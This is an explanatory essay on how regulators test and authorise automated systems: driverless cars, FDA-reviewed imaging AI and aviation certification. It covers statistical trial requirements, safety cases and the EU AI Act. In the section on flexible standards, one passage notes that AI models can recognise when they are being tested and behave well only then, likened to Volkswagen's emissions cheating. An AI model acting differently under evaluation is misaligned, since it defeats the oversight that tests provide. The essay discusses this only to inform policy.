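At the time of the Tempe crash, the main federal document on testing automated cars was voluntary guidance from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety. The guidance, issued in 2017, listed 12 safety topics, including object detection and cybersecurity, and the agency invited developers to publish a self-assessment covering them.

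The NTSB found that only 16 developers had submitted a self-assessment by the time of its 2019 report, while 62 had permits to test automated cars in California. The self-assessments varied greatly in detail. NHTSA gave little advice on how to achieve the safety goals and published no evaluation of the submissions. Uber submitted its self-assessment in November 2018, almost eight months after the crash.

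The NTSB recommended that NHTSA make the self-assessments mandatory and evaluate them, but it could not compel the agency to act. NHTSA (2020) replied that it knew of no consensus among developers on how to evaluate the information for safety, and that the voluntary approach was the "best and quickest way" to advance transparency and safety. NIST later gave a similar reason for leaving numbers out of the AI RMF.

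Pennsylvania's experience suggests that reviewers can be useful without an agreed metric. After the crash, the state introduced a voluntary permit for testing automated cars, and all six developers testing there applied. Officials sent every application back for more documents or clarification before granting a permit. The NTSB notes that nobody had studied whether state rules like these reduced crashes. But the reviewers evidently found gaps in the paperwork, and they could have found one like Uber's missing safety plan.

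### What binds developers of driverless cars now

No US federal rule requires developers of driverless cars to follow ISO 26262, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 or UL 4600. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles to the federal safety standards, which set no minimum level of performance for automated driving systems. Some existing rules assume a human driver. In June 2026, the Department of Transportation proposed dropping the requirement for brake pedals in highly automated cars, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*.

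NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires certain manufacturers and operators to report specified crashes involving automated driving systems or "Level 2" systems, which steer and control speed while a human supervises. The current version took effect on 16 June 2025, according to a supporting statement from the Department of Transportation. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* explains that Level 2 crashes no longer have to be reported just because the car needs towing, provided that nobody died or went to hospital, no airbag deployed, and the car did not hit a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user.

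NHTSA can also investigate safety defects and order recalls. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reports that the agency is examining nearly 2,900 of Waymo's driverless taxis. Waymo had changed its software to stop the taxis from illegally passing stopped school buses, but reports of such incidents continued. Testing the new software before release might have shown whether the fix worked, but NHTSA now has to judge it from how the taxis behave on the road.

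The agency has set a more conventional test for automatic emergency braking, in which a car brakes by itself when a camera or another sensor detects an obstacle. Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 will require most new light vehicles to avoid hitting other vehicles and pedestrian dummies in a series of tests at increasing speeds. The agency has set the pass mark, and a tester can see whether the car touched the dummy.

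Carmakers were due to comply with the automatic emergency braking mandate by September 2029, but on 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed giving the larger ones until September 2031. The announcement's title, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, makes the delay sound final, but the agency is still inviting comments. Its preliminary tests of 2025 models found that current systems struggle to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in low light. A fixed test revealed this weakness, but carmakers do not have to correct it until the deadline.

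In July, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the government is working on new requirements for how driverless cars behave on the road. The same month, the head of NHTSA told companies to deal quickly with a "clear pattern" of self-driving cars interfering with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). According to an entry in the federal regulatory agenda, published by the Office of Management and Budget, NHTSA plans to seek comments on how to assess automated driving. The agency expects eventually to identify skills that testers can check with "objective, practicable, and repeatable" tests.

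### The UN rules

In June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving. Manufacturers will need an audited safety management system, credible test methods, evidence that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, and a way to record data and monitor performance after launch, according to *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026).

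Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes a January draft that requires the system to perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". People could disagree about what threshold this rule sets. A careful driver occasionally hits a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van, so the manufacturer and the reviewer have to agree on what such a driver could have avoided. According to a report of the forum's March session, reproduced by the regulatory tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

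The forum adopted the same requirements under two international agreements, and who must comply depends on the agreement. Regulation 185, under a 1958 agreement, is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* quotes an official who expects it to enter into force in January 2027. UN News gave an earlier date, about a month after adoption, but January fits the usual waiting period under the 1958 agreement. On that timetable, Regulation 185 is not yet binding in December 2026. Older UN regulations are already binding in countries that apply them, including Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping and Regulation 152 on emergency braking, which requires tests with a pedestrian dummy.

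The United States, Canada and China voted for the version of the autonomous vehicle rules that falls under a 1998 agreement, which does not provide for mutual recognition. That version calls for a safety case and testing in simulation, on a track and on real roads, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, explains that each country then implements this version through its own regulatory process. The US vote therefore creates no duty for an American developer until NHTSA writes its own rule.

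### How the FDA uses standards and test evidence

In the United States, software that analyses medical images to help diagnose disease is generally a medical device. Most imaging AI has reached the market through 510(k), a process in which the FDA clears a product after the manufacturer shows that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can instead go through a process called De Novo, and later products can be compared to that device in their own 510(k) submissions.

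The FDA publishes a list of consensus standards it recognises. A manufacturer that declares its product conforms to one of them can submit less documentation on that point. Using a recognised standard is normally voluntary, since the manufacturer can provide other evidence instead. But a false declaration is illegal, and the FDA can ask for the data supporting any declaration, so a declaration to the FDA carries more weight than a supplier's statement that it "follows NIST".

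Recognised standards cover matters such as electrical safety, software development and risk management. The main risk standard is ISO 14971, and Kapusta and colleagues point to a companion document, BS/AAMI 34971, on applying it to machine learning. ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to set criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify the acceptable level. Map 1.5 in the AI RMF also leaves that level unspecified, but for medical devices an FDA reviewer can reject the manufacturer's evidence.

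How manufacturers test accuracy depends on what the software does. For software that marks suspicious areas on a scan, a manufacturer may ask radiologists to read the same cases with and without its help, and can check their readings against biopsies or the judgment of an expert panel. FDA regulations for some software of this type require results showing that it improves readers' performance, but set no minimum for the improvement. They also require a test set with "a sufficient number of cases from important cohorts", such as patients with other diseases or images from different types of scanner, which could reveal a weakness that an average would hide.

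A system that works without a doctor interpreting the image needs stronger evidence. IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in 2018, uses photographs of the retina to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues tested it on 900 people with diabetes at ten clinics (*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*, 2018). Before the trial, they set targets of 85% for sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom the system detects) and 82.5% for specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it clears).

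The system met both targets, with a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could be below the target. Anyone can see this limitation because the researchers published the target, the result and the uncertainty.

### Approving updates in advance

Manufacturers often want to retrain their software after it reaches the market. A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally requires a new submission to the FDA. In 2022, Congress gave manufacturers another option, a "predetermined change control plan", which the FDA reviews with the original product.

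FDA guidance says that such a plan should describe the changes the manufacturer intends to make, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan.

Suppose a company sells software that detects collapsed lungs on X-rays and wants to retrain it for a new type of portable X-ray machine. Its plan might require a test on 500 new images from at least three hospitals, and allow the release only if sensitivity is at least 90% and no lower than before. If the retrained software finds 89% of collapsed lungs, the company cannot release it under the plan. Nor can a director lower the limit to 88% by signing a memo, as the warehouse company's director might under ISO/IEC 42001, because the 90% limit is part of the plan the FDA authorised.

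The plan has to be specific for this to work, because a promise to "maintain clinically acceptable performance" would let the company judge its own update. The 500 images could also become less useful if the company tested many versions on them and released the one with the best score, so a good plan would limit how often the company can reuse them.

### What the public record shows

The FDA sees more evidence than it publishes. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examined the public documents for 903 AI devices, 692 of them (77%) for radiology. According to the documents, 505 devices (56%) had a clinical performance study and 218 (24%) did not. The documents for the remaining 180 did not make clear whether there had been one.

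Few of the studies resembled the IDx-DR trial. Of the 505 devices with a clinical study, 41 had a prospective one, in which researchers plan the test before collecting the data, and 12 had a randomised one. The documents reported sensitivity for only 183 of the 505 devices, results by sex for 145, and results by age group for 117. A hospital could therefore buy a cleared product and find no public information on whether it works equally well for older and younger patients.

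These figures describe the public documents, so they probably understate what manufacturers submitted. Some products also do not need a clinical study, such as software that only measures the size of an organ, which engineers can check against known dimensions. Even so, a hospital that cannot see the results has to rely on the FDA's judgement, much as a buyer shown an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate relies on the auditor's. The FDA reviewer, however, has at least considered evidence about the product itself.

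AI medical devices can still have problems after they are cleared. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Patel and colleagues, 2025) found that 60 of 950 AI devices accounted for 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the most common cause was errors in diagnosis or measurement. Recalls were more common among devices without reported clinical validation, but this does not prove that better studies would have prevented them, since large companies with many customers may detect and report more faults.

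### Who checks, and when

| | Driverless cars in the US | Driverless cars under UN Regulation 185 | Imaging AI that the FDA reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The developer | The manufacturer, with checks by an approval authority | The manufacturer, often with hospitals and outside doctors |
| Who sets the criterion | The developer | The regulation sets a general benchmark, and the manufacturer must show that it meets it | The manufacturer usually proposes it, and the FDA decides whether the evidence is sufficient |
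| Who sees the evidence | The developer, plus NHTSA when it demands records | The approval authority | The FDA, while the public sees a summary |
| What happens after failure | Crash reports, and possibly an investigation and a recall | Reports to the authority, which can restrict or withdraw approval | Reports of deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions, and possibly a recall |

The American systems for cars and medical devices differ partly because a representative test is harder for a regulator to specify for a driverless car than for eye-screening software. A manufacturer can collect several hundred retinal photographs, establish the correct answer for each, and run its software on all of them. But a car's surroundings change in response to its movements, and the most dangerous situations are rare.

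The law explains much of the remaining difference between car and medical device testing. Since 1966, US vehicle law has relied on manufacturers to certify their own vehicles, whereas Congress gave the FDA broad powers in 1976 to review medical devices before sale. Regulation 185 shows that an authority can review a driverless car in advance by examining the safety case and the evidence behind it, even without a complete set of pass-or-fail tests. In Tempe, a reviewer with that power could have asked Uber before the first drive how its software would respond to a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk.

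## Can a standard set pass-or-fail safety tests for AI?

A standard can set a pass-or-fail safety test for an AI system with a known use and failures that testers can count, such as a camera that should detect pedestrians. But no single pass mark would suit every AI system, and some harms are so rare that nobody could run enough trials to show that a system keeps them below a sensible limit. Regulators in aviation and nuclear power deal with rare harms by reviewing a technical argument before they allow operation. Two recent proposals would do something similar for AI.

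### The case for requiring permission

A company that deploys an AI system gets the benefits, while other people often bear much of the risk. Under the AI RMF, the company also decides whether its system has failed, and no outsider has the authority to reject it.

Saparning (2026) argues in *AI Deployment Authorisation* that an organisation can comply fully with the framework and still not know whether its system is safe enough for a hospital or a power grid. The organisation ends up with "risk narratives and mitigation plans, but not a deployment license". Saparning similarly argues that ISO standards can show that a company followed the right procedures but not whether a particular system may run in a particular place.

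*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes putting the burden of proof on developers of high-risk AI. Regulators would set a limit for each category of risk, and developers would have to show that their activities stay below those limits. A lack of evidence of danger would not be enough. The paper's illustrative limits are a one in 100,000 chance of AI-enabled biological weapons that create a major global security risk, a one in 10,000 chance of misinformation that seriously threatens democratic institutions, and a one in 1,000 chance of an unexpected economic shock.

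These limits are more definite than anything in the AI RMF, but they have no time period. A chance of one in 100,000 per year adds up to about one in 10,000 over a decade. It also matters whether the limit applies to each model, each developer or the whole industry, because twenty developers who each stay just below it could together create nearly twenty times the risk.

Under this proposal, developers could present evidence about a model's behaviour, its internal workings and how they built it, and about the company's security, safety culture and emergency plans. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that some of this evidence was weak in 2024. Attackers could easily make models misbehave, and research on models' internal workings had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument. A regulator that applied the limits strictly might have had to refuse every advanced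 model. Supporters could reply that a burden of proof is meant to block models that developers can't show to be safe, but this would have amounted to a ban on advanced models until the science improved.

Saparning proposes a scoring system instead. An assessor would score each deployment from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment with human goals, effects on third parties, human control, and auditability. The deployment would receive a digitally signed certificate only if every score reached the threshold for that jurisdiction and use. In safety-critical settings, the lower end of each score's confidence interval would also have to reach the threshold. The authority could revoke the certificate after a serious incident or a change in the model.

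This would give an outsider real power, and hospitals and warehouses could have different thresholds. But Saparning leaves the thresholds to each jurisdiction, and the scores are supposed to come from standardised test suites, which do not exist for many uses. Saparning also defines "risk" as the expected probability and severity of harm, yet a deployment passes if its scores are high enough, so the rule works only if a high risk score means that the system is safe.

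### How many trials does a limit require?

Suppose a regulator requires the forklift camera from the earlier examples to miss fewer than one person in 10,000. If the true miss rate is p and the trials are independent, the camera has a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ of detecting n people in a row. To have 95% confidence that the rate is below p, testers need a run of successes so long that a camera with a miss rate of exactly p would achieve it no more than 5% of the time:

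(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). The top of the fraction is about −3, and for small p the bottom is about −p, so n must be at least about 3/p. For a limit of one in 10,000, the testers need about 30,000 trials without a miss.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise assume a technique is safe because nothing went wrong in a few operations. The 95% describes the test, not the chance that the camera is safe, which also depends on how good the camera was likely to be before anyone tested it.

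If the camera misses anyone during the test, the testers need more trials to support the same limit.

| Limit on the miss rate | Trials needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 | 630,000 |

At one staged crossing a minute, 300 trials take five hours, while 30,000 take about twelve and a half 40-hour weeks. A warehouse operator could easily run the first test, and a forklift manufacturer could probably run the second.

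A test that allows no misses will also reject many good cameras. If the limit is one miss in 10,000 trials and a camera's true miss rate is one in 20,000, the camera has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a miss. For a 95% chance of passing, it would need a miss rate about 58 times lower than the limit. A standard can reduce this problem by allowing a few misses in a longer test, at extra cost.

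### 275 million miles without a death

*Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. The United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Treating each mile as a trial, Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Google's test cars drove themselves about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015.

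Even 275 million miles of driving would show only that the cars were probably no deadlier than human drivers. To have an 80% chance of showing a 20% improvement at the same confidence level, the fleet would need to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND's estimates in the billions of miles for relying on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. The criticism doesn't affect the estimate of 275 million miles, which comes from the formula above. It also makes little difference to the 11 billion, because a fleet 20% safer than human drivers would still have about 99 deaths over that distance, enough for the approximation to work well. It matters more for large improvements, such as halving the fatality rate, for which Kalra and Paddock's formula gives about 1.1 billion miles, with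 only about six expected deaths.

The human benchmark also changes. The US rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, but was back up to 1.20 in 2024. Using the 2024 rate would reduce the 275 million miles to about 250 million.

Waymo had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026. This is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock require, but their figure assumes that nobody dies. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo taxi, and one person was killed. Kalra and Paddock do not separate deaths by fault, and a single death raises their requirement to about 435 million miles.

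Less severe crashes are much easier to measure because they are more common. Kalra and Paddock estimated that 161 million miles would be enough to detect a 20% reduction in reported injuries. Waymo says its taxis had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. An independent study found a 68% lower crash rate over about 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). This is good evidence that the taxis are safer on average. But Waymo obtained most of it by carrying passengers on public roads, so a regulator could not have demanded it before allowing the service to start.

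### When the calculation breaks down

The rule of three assumes that the trials resemble actual use. Suppose the forklift camera detects 30,000 standing adults without a miss, but one person in 100 at the warehouse is crouching. If the camera misses all of the crouching people, its true miss rate is at least 1%, or 100 times the limit, even though the rule's arithmetic was correct. Results can also vary by location. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out one city as an exception to the average.

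The trials must also be independent. A tester could extract 30,000 images from 30 videos of people crossing an aisle. If the camera tends to detect the person in either all of a video's images or none of them, the test has closer to 30 independent trials than 30,000, and a perfect score rules out only miss rates above about 10%. This problem is easy to overlook when the result is reported only as "30,000 images without a miss".

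Conditions may also change after the test. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo paused its driverless freeway rides across the United States in November 2026, after repeated incidents in construction zones led California regulators to intervene. A good average safety record over hundreds of millions of miles, many on city streets, is weak evidence of how a car will handle a closed freeway lane.

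Software updates raise a harder problem because, on a strict view, trials run before an update tested a different system. A forklift supplier that releases new software every month would need 30,000 new trials each time. In practice, engineers may have good reason to think that a display update doesn't affect the camera. They can say much less about a retrained model, because improving its detection of people at night could worsen it in daylight. Waymo's 270 million miles also span years of software changes, so the total is better evidence about the company's record than about its latest release.

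*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message on a mailing list for safety engineers, defends the simple calculation as a check on overconfidence. People claim very high levels of safety on evidence that would be far too little even if nothing changed and all of it were relevant. A claim that rests on trials alone must therefore pass this check, but passing isn't sufficient to establish the claim.

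### What aircraft certification involves

Saparning says that every other safety-critical technology needs certification before deployment. This is too broad, since US carmakers certify their own vehicles. It is true of airliners, however. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves the design, and each aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate.

Some of the requirements resemble the tests critics want for AI. For example, the manufacturer of an airliner with more than 44 passenger seats must show that everyone on board can get out within 90 seconds using no more than half of the emergency exits.

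For the rarest and worst failures, aircraft engineers calculate the risk from the design instead of measuring it in tests. The FAA requires catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable", which its guidance interprets as about one in a billion per flight hour. By the rule of three, demonstrating this through testing would take 3 billion hours without such a failure, or about 340 years of nonstop flying by 1,000 aircraft. Engineers can instead calculate that if two independent control channels each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both will fail in the same hour is one in 10 billion. Nuclear engineers do much the same. Wasil and colleagues cite a US requirement that reactor designs keep the expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years, which would take about 30,000 years to demonstrate by running a single test reactor.

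Software does not wear out as a pump does, so engineers cannot look up its failure rate in the same way. For aircraft software, they usually follow DO-178C, an industry standard that the FAA accepts. It specifies how to develop, review and test the software, and it requires more work when a failure would be more dangerous, but it does not set a maximum failure rate. Even in aviation, then, the case that software is safe rests largely on how people built and checked it. ISO/IEC 42001 also concentrates on process, but DO-178C is far more detailed, and the FAA can refuse to certify the aircraft.

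The FAA requires airlines to have a safety management system, in which they identify hazards and assess the risks. This contradicts Saparning's further claim that aviation regulators "do not ask airlines to map risk". Aviation combines risk management with permission to operate, so it is a poor case for replacing one with the other.

The engineers' methods would also be hard to apply to AI. Two pedestrian detectors trained on similar images may both miss the same crouching worker, so it would be wrong to multiply their miss rates as if they were independent. A reviewer also can't trace the requirement to recognise pedestrians to particular lines of code in a neural network, as they could in conventional software.

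Certification can fail too. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017 after delegating much of the work to Boeing. Flight-control software that could react to a single faulty sensor contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft in March 2019, after several other countries had done so, and kept it grounded until November 2020. The initial review had missed a fatal flaw, but the FAA still protected later passengers by withdrawing permission to fly. The aircraft comparison is therefore a good argument for outside control over deployment, but a much weaker one for the idea that a test score can settle whether an AI system is safe.

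### The defence of flexible standards

TechNet (2025), a US association of technology company executives, praised NIST for planning a flexible standard on AI testing instead of "mandating prescriptive TEVV methods" (testing, evaluation, verification and validation). Many of TechNet's members develop AI and have an interest in avoiding mandatory tests. There are still good arguments for flexibility, but most of them are objections only to certain kinds of pass-or-fail threshold.

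Harm depends on how people use a system, so a single limit on miss rates would have ranked the two warehouses in the wrong order. NIST takes this view in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which introduces a draft method for organisations to design assessments around their own needs. The argument rules out a universal limit on error rates, but not a separate limit for each use, which Saparning's proposal already allows.

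NIST's point about the lack of agreed metrics still holds for many AI risks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations are "only beginning to emerge". In July 2026, an international network of government AI institutes completed its first guidance on good evaluation practice, but its members were still discussing open questions about testing AI agents, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

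The lack of a valid measure is a reason not to set a numerical threshold, because a precise limit on a meaningless score could do more harm than good. This objection is weak for the forklift camera, whose failures are easy to count. Where nobody can measure a system's risks, a regulator could reasonably restrict its use because of that uncertainty, so the objection doesn't show that a company should be free to deploy it.

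Developers can also game a fixed test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution during it. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. Wasil and colleagues point out that AI models can sometimes recognise when they are being tested, so a model's good behaviour could be misleading even if its developer did not intend to cheat. These are stronger objections to a predictable test than to a limit. Volkswagen's conduct was illegal because the limit existed, and researchers exposed it by measuring the cars' emissions on the road.

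Tests also become outdated. NIST cites the rapid pace of AI development and the "extent of flux" in testing methods as reasons for leaving detailed methods out of its proposed testing standard. This is a good reason to keep a list of test images out of a law that takes ten years to amend, but a limit on forklift collisions with people still applies when cameras improve. Kalra and Paddock recommend regulation that includes pilot studies and scheduled reviews from the start, so officials can update requirements as they learn more.

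The remaining argument is that pass-or-fail tests could drive small suppliers out of the market, because a test with 30,000 trials costs roughly the same whether a company sells ten forklifts or 10,000. Lawmakers could exempt low-risk uses or pay for a test facility that suppliers can share. A looser safety limit for small firms would be harder to justify, because their forklifts injure people just as badly.

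NIST and TechNet object mainly to prescribed methods. A regulator could instead set only a limit and let each company choose how to show that it complies, as Wasil and colleagues suggest. This works if the regulator has experts who can recognise a test that is too easy. Without them, it would be safer to prescribe at least the test conditions and the minimum number of trials, even though companies would lose some flexibility.

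### Publishing every result

The least intrusive option would let each company set its own pass mark but require it to publish its test results. Buyers could then compare suppliers, and injured workers could find out what the company knew.

Publication would also make it harder for companies to report only their good results. A camera that misses an average of one person in 10,000 has a 5% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a miss. If a company tests ten equally poor versions, it has a 40% chance of getting at least one perfect result, which would mislead readers if published alone. To prevent this, the company would need to register each test before running it and publish every outcome, as US law already requires for many clinical trials. It would also need to report the software version, the test conditions and the number of trials.

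A company could disclose a terrible test result and still keep selling the product. Disclosure works best when buyers understand the results and would bear the harm themselves, but a warehouse worker, for example, can be injured by a forklift that the employer chose.

The White House's voluntary framework for testing advanced AI models shows how little outsiders can learn without a disclosure rule. The White House said on 3 August 2026 that it had finalised the framework, but it did not release the document or the metrics (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). In November, the administration declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. If a company announces that its model has gone through this framework,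 the public cannot tell what the company had to do.

### NIST's tests on hidden data

An independent tester can prevent companies from choosing easy questions or training their models on the answers. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a voluntary programme launched in July 2026, works this way. Organisations supply unpublished datasets, developers submit models, and NIST runs the models on the data in a closed environment. According to the *AITE Overview*, NIST posts the results for every submitted system and names the organisation that submitted it.

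The programme began with three tests.

| Task | Trials | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting data from quantum dots, tiny devices that can hold single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Checking variants in human genomes | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Recognising public safety events in images | 3,000 | Detection cost, a weighted combination of misses and false alarms |

The rule of three fits the genome test best. A model that made no errors in 10,000 independent trials would probably have a true error rate below three in 10,000 on similar data. The rule does not fit the quantum dot test, which measures how far off the answers are, or the public safety test, where different mixtures of misses and false alarms can produce the same score.

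AITE is still small. It launched with results for one model, but NIST eventually hopes to have hundreds of tasks and to publish a measure of uncertainty with each score (NIST, 2026). If the programme grows as planned, a group of warehouse owners could supply 30,000 unpublished images of people standing, crouching and carrying boxes, and find out which models miss the fewest people. Those results would be far more useful to them than a supplier's own figures.

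AITE tests models and not whole products, so its results would not show whether the truck stops in time. NIST's *FAQs* also warn users not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks, and state that the results are not an endorsement. NIST sets no pass mark and cannot take a poor model off the market. Developers can also test their models privately and submit them only once they expect good scores. Hidden test data will become less useful if developers can submit many versions and learn from the scores.

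The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to support accreditation, funding and independence in AI evaluation. It says that safety claims for AI systems still rely "entirely" on companies' own evaluations or on evaluators the companies select. That is an exaggeration, given NIST's face recognition tests, but a company does create a conflict of interest when it chooses its own evaluator. Access alone does not solve the problem, since companies that have promised to let outsiders in may still not produce useful results, as Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) points out.

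### Requiring an argument

A regulator could require a safety case, like the one for the driverless shuttle. This is the nearest equivalent to how the FAA deals with catastrophic failures, and it suits harms that are too rare to count. Under the assurance framework by Kapusta and colleagues, for example, developers define their claims and decide in advance what evidence they need. The system counts as "assured" only after the relevant stakeholders have accepted the argument. The developers must then reassess the system regularly and after every major change, so they could not rely on an earlier model's results after retraining it.

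Combining trials with other evidence may greatly reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose earlier versions and the design give engineers good reason to believe that a new forklift camera has a 90% chance of missing only one person in 100,000 and a 10% chance of a defect that makes it miss one in 1,000. After 3,000 trials without a miss, the probability of the defect falls from 10% to about 0.6%. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback recommend using all the available information in this way when a test produces no failures.

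The result depends on the starting estimate. If the engineers had started with a 50% chance of the defect, the same trials would have reduced it to about 5%. The camera's supplier has a commercial reason to choose a low starting estimate, so an outside reviewer needs to check the evidence for it.

Kapusta and colleagues do not set acceptable levels of performance or risk, and they let each organisation decide who is responsible for the work. Under their process, the warehouse company would have to explain why it considers a 2% miss rate acceptable. Someone with authority over the company would still have to decide whether the explanation is good enough.

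### Setting limits for each sector

Sector regulators are better placed to set the limit, because they know how people use the product and what happens when it fails. They can also decide how much harm to allow and calculate from that what the test must show. Suppose a workplace safety regulator allows a forklift to drive at an unseen person no more than once in 1,000 working days, and drivers overlook one in 200 of the people the camera misses. At the parcel depot, with 500 crossings a day, the camera could miss no more than one person in 2,500, which would take about 7,500 trials without a miss to demonstrate. At the cold store, with 50 crossings a day, it could miss up to one in 250, and about 750 trials without a miss would be enough.

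Both sites would have the same safety limit but different tests, which answers the objection that harm depends on use. The camera that misses 2% of people would fail at both, and neither company could make it pass by changing its tolerance. The regulator would still need to check the other figures. For example, one in 200 could be too optimistic for the night shift, because a driver is more likely to overlook someone in the dark, when the camera may also perform badly.

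Sector limits take time to write, and some products won't clearly belong to any regulator. General-purpose AI models are even harder to cover. A hospital regulator can test a chatbot that advises patients, and a financial regulator can test one that assesses loans, even if both use the same model. But no sector regulator is responsible for every way someone might misuse that model. Nobody can run 300,000 trials of its effect on the world either, so the developer would have to rely on an argument to show that it meets a limit like Wasil and colleagues' one in 100,000 for biological weapons. The regulator would need enough expertise to reject a bad argument.

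## How can a voluntary standard gain legal force?

A voluntary standard gains legal force when a legislature, regulator, buyer or court attaches consequences to following or ignoring it. The EU's AI Act does this most thoroughly, because it requires testing and relies on standards to explain how to comply. The American routes are less thorough, and most of them give a company some credit for following a framework, or penalise it for making false claims, without requiring any particular test.

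### Harmonised standards and the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its most demanding duties on the providers of "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems for recruitment, credit scoring and remote facial recognition, as well as safety components in some products that EU law already regulates. A provider is the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. Under Article 9, the provider must test a high-risk system before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. Under Article 15, the provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use.

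This duty is stricter than Measure 2.6 in the AI RMF. The provider still proposes the threshold, but must do so before the test, and a national authority can reject it as unsuitable. A vendor of watchlist software, for example, could not write "low" as its limit on false alerts. The authority can demand the vendor's documents, order corrections to the software, and take it off the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

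The EU AI Act does not specify a good test or a suitable threshold for each kind of system. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply this detail. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write a standard, and their committees draft it. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must then presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers.

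The standard remains voluntary because a provider can prove compliance another way, though that will often be slower and less certain. The presumption can also be rebutted. If an authority finds that the watchlist software performs far worse than the vendor stated, it can act even though the vendor followed the standard.

For facial recognition, a harmonised standard can reduce outside checking. The provider of a biometric system must normally have it assessed by an independent "notified body", but a provider that has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards can choose to assess itself. If the standard on accuracy were vague, the provider would be judging its own software against an accuracy limit it had set itself, at least until an authority investigated.

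The Commission requested the standards in 2023, and the committees missed the original deadline of April 2025. In July 2026, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first published standard supporting the Act. EN 18286 covers a provider's quality management system. The Commission has since cited it in the Official Journal, and it has applied as a harmonised standard since 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. The other requested standards, on risk management, accuracy and robustness, should cover testing in more detail.

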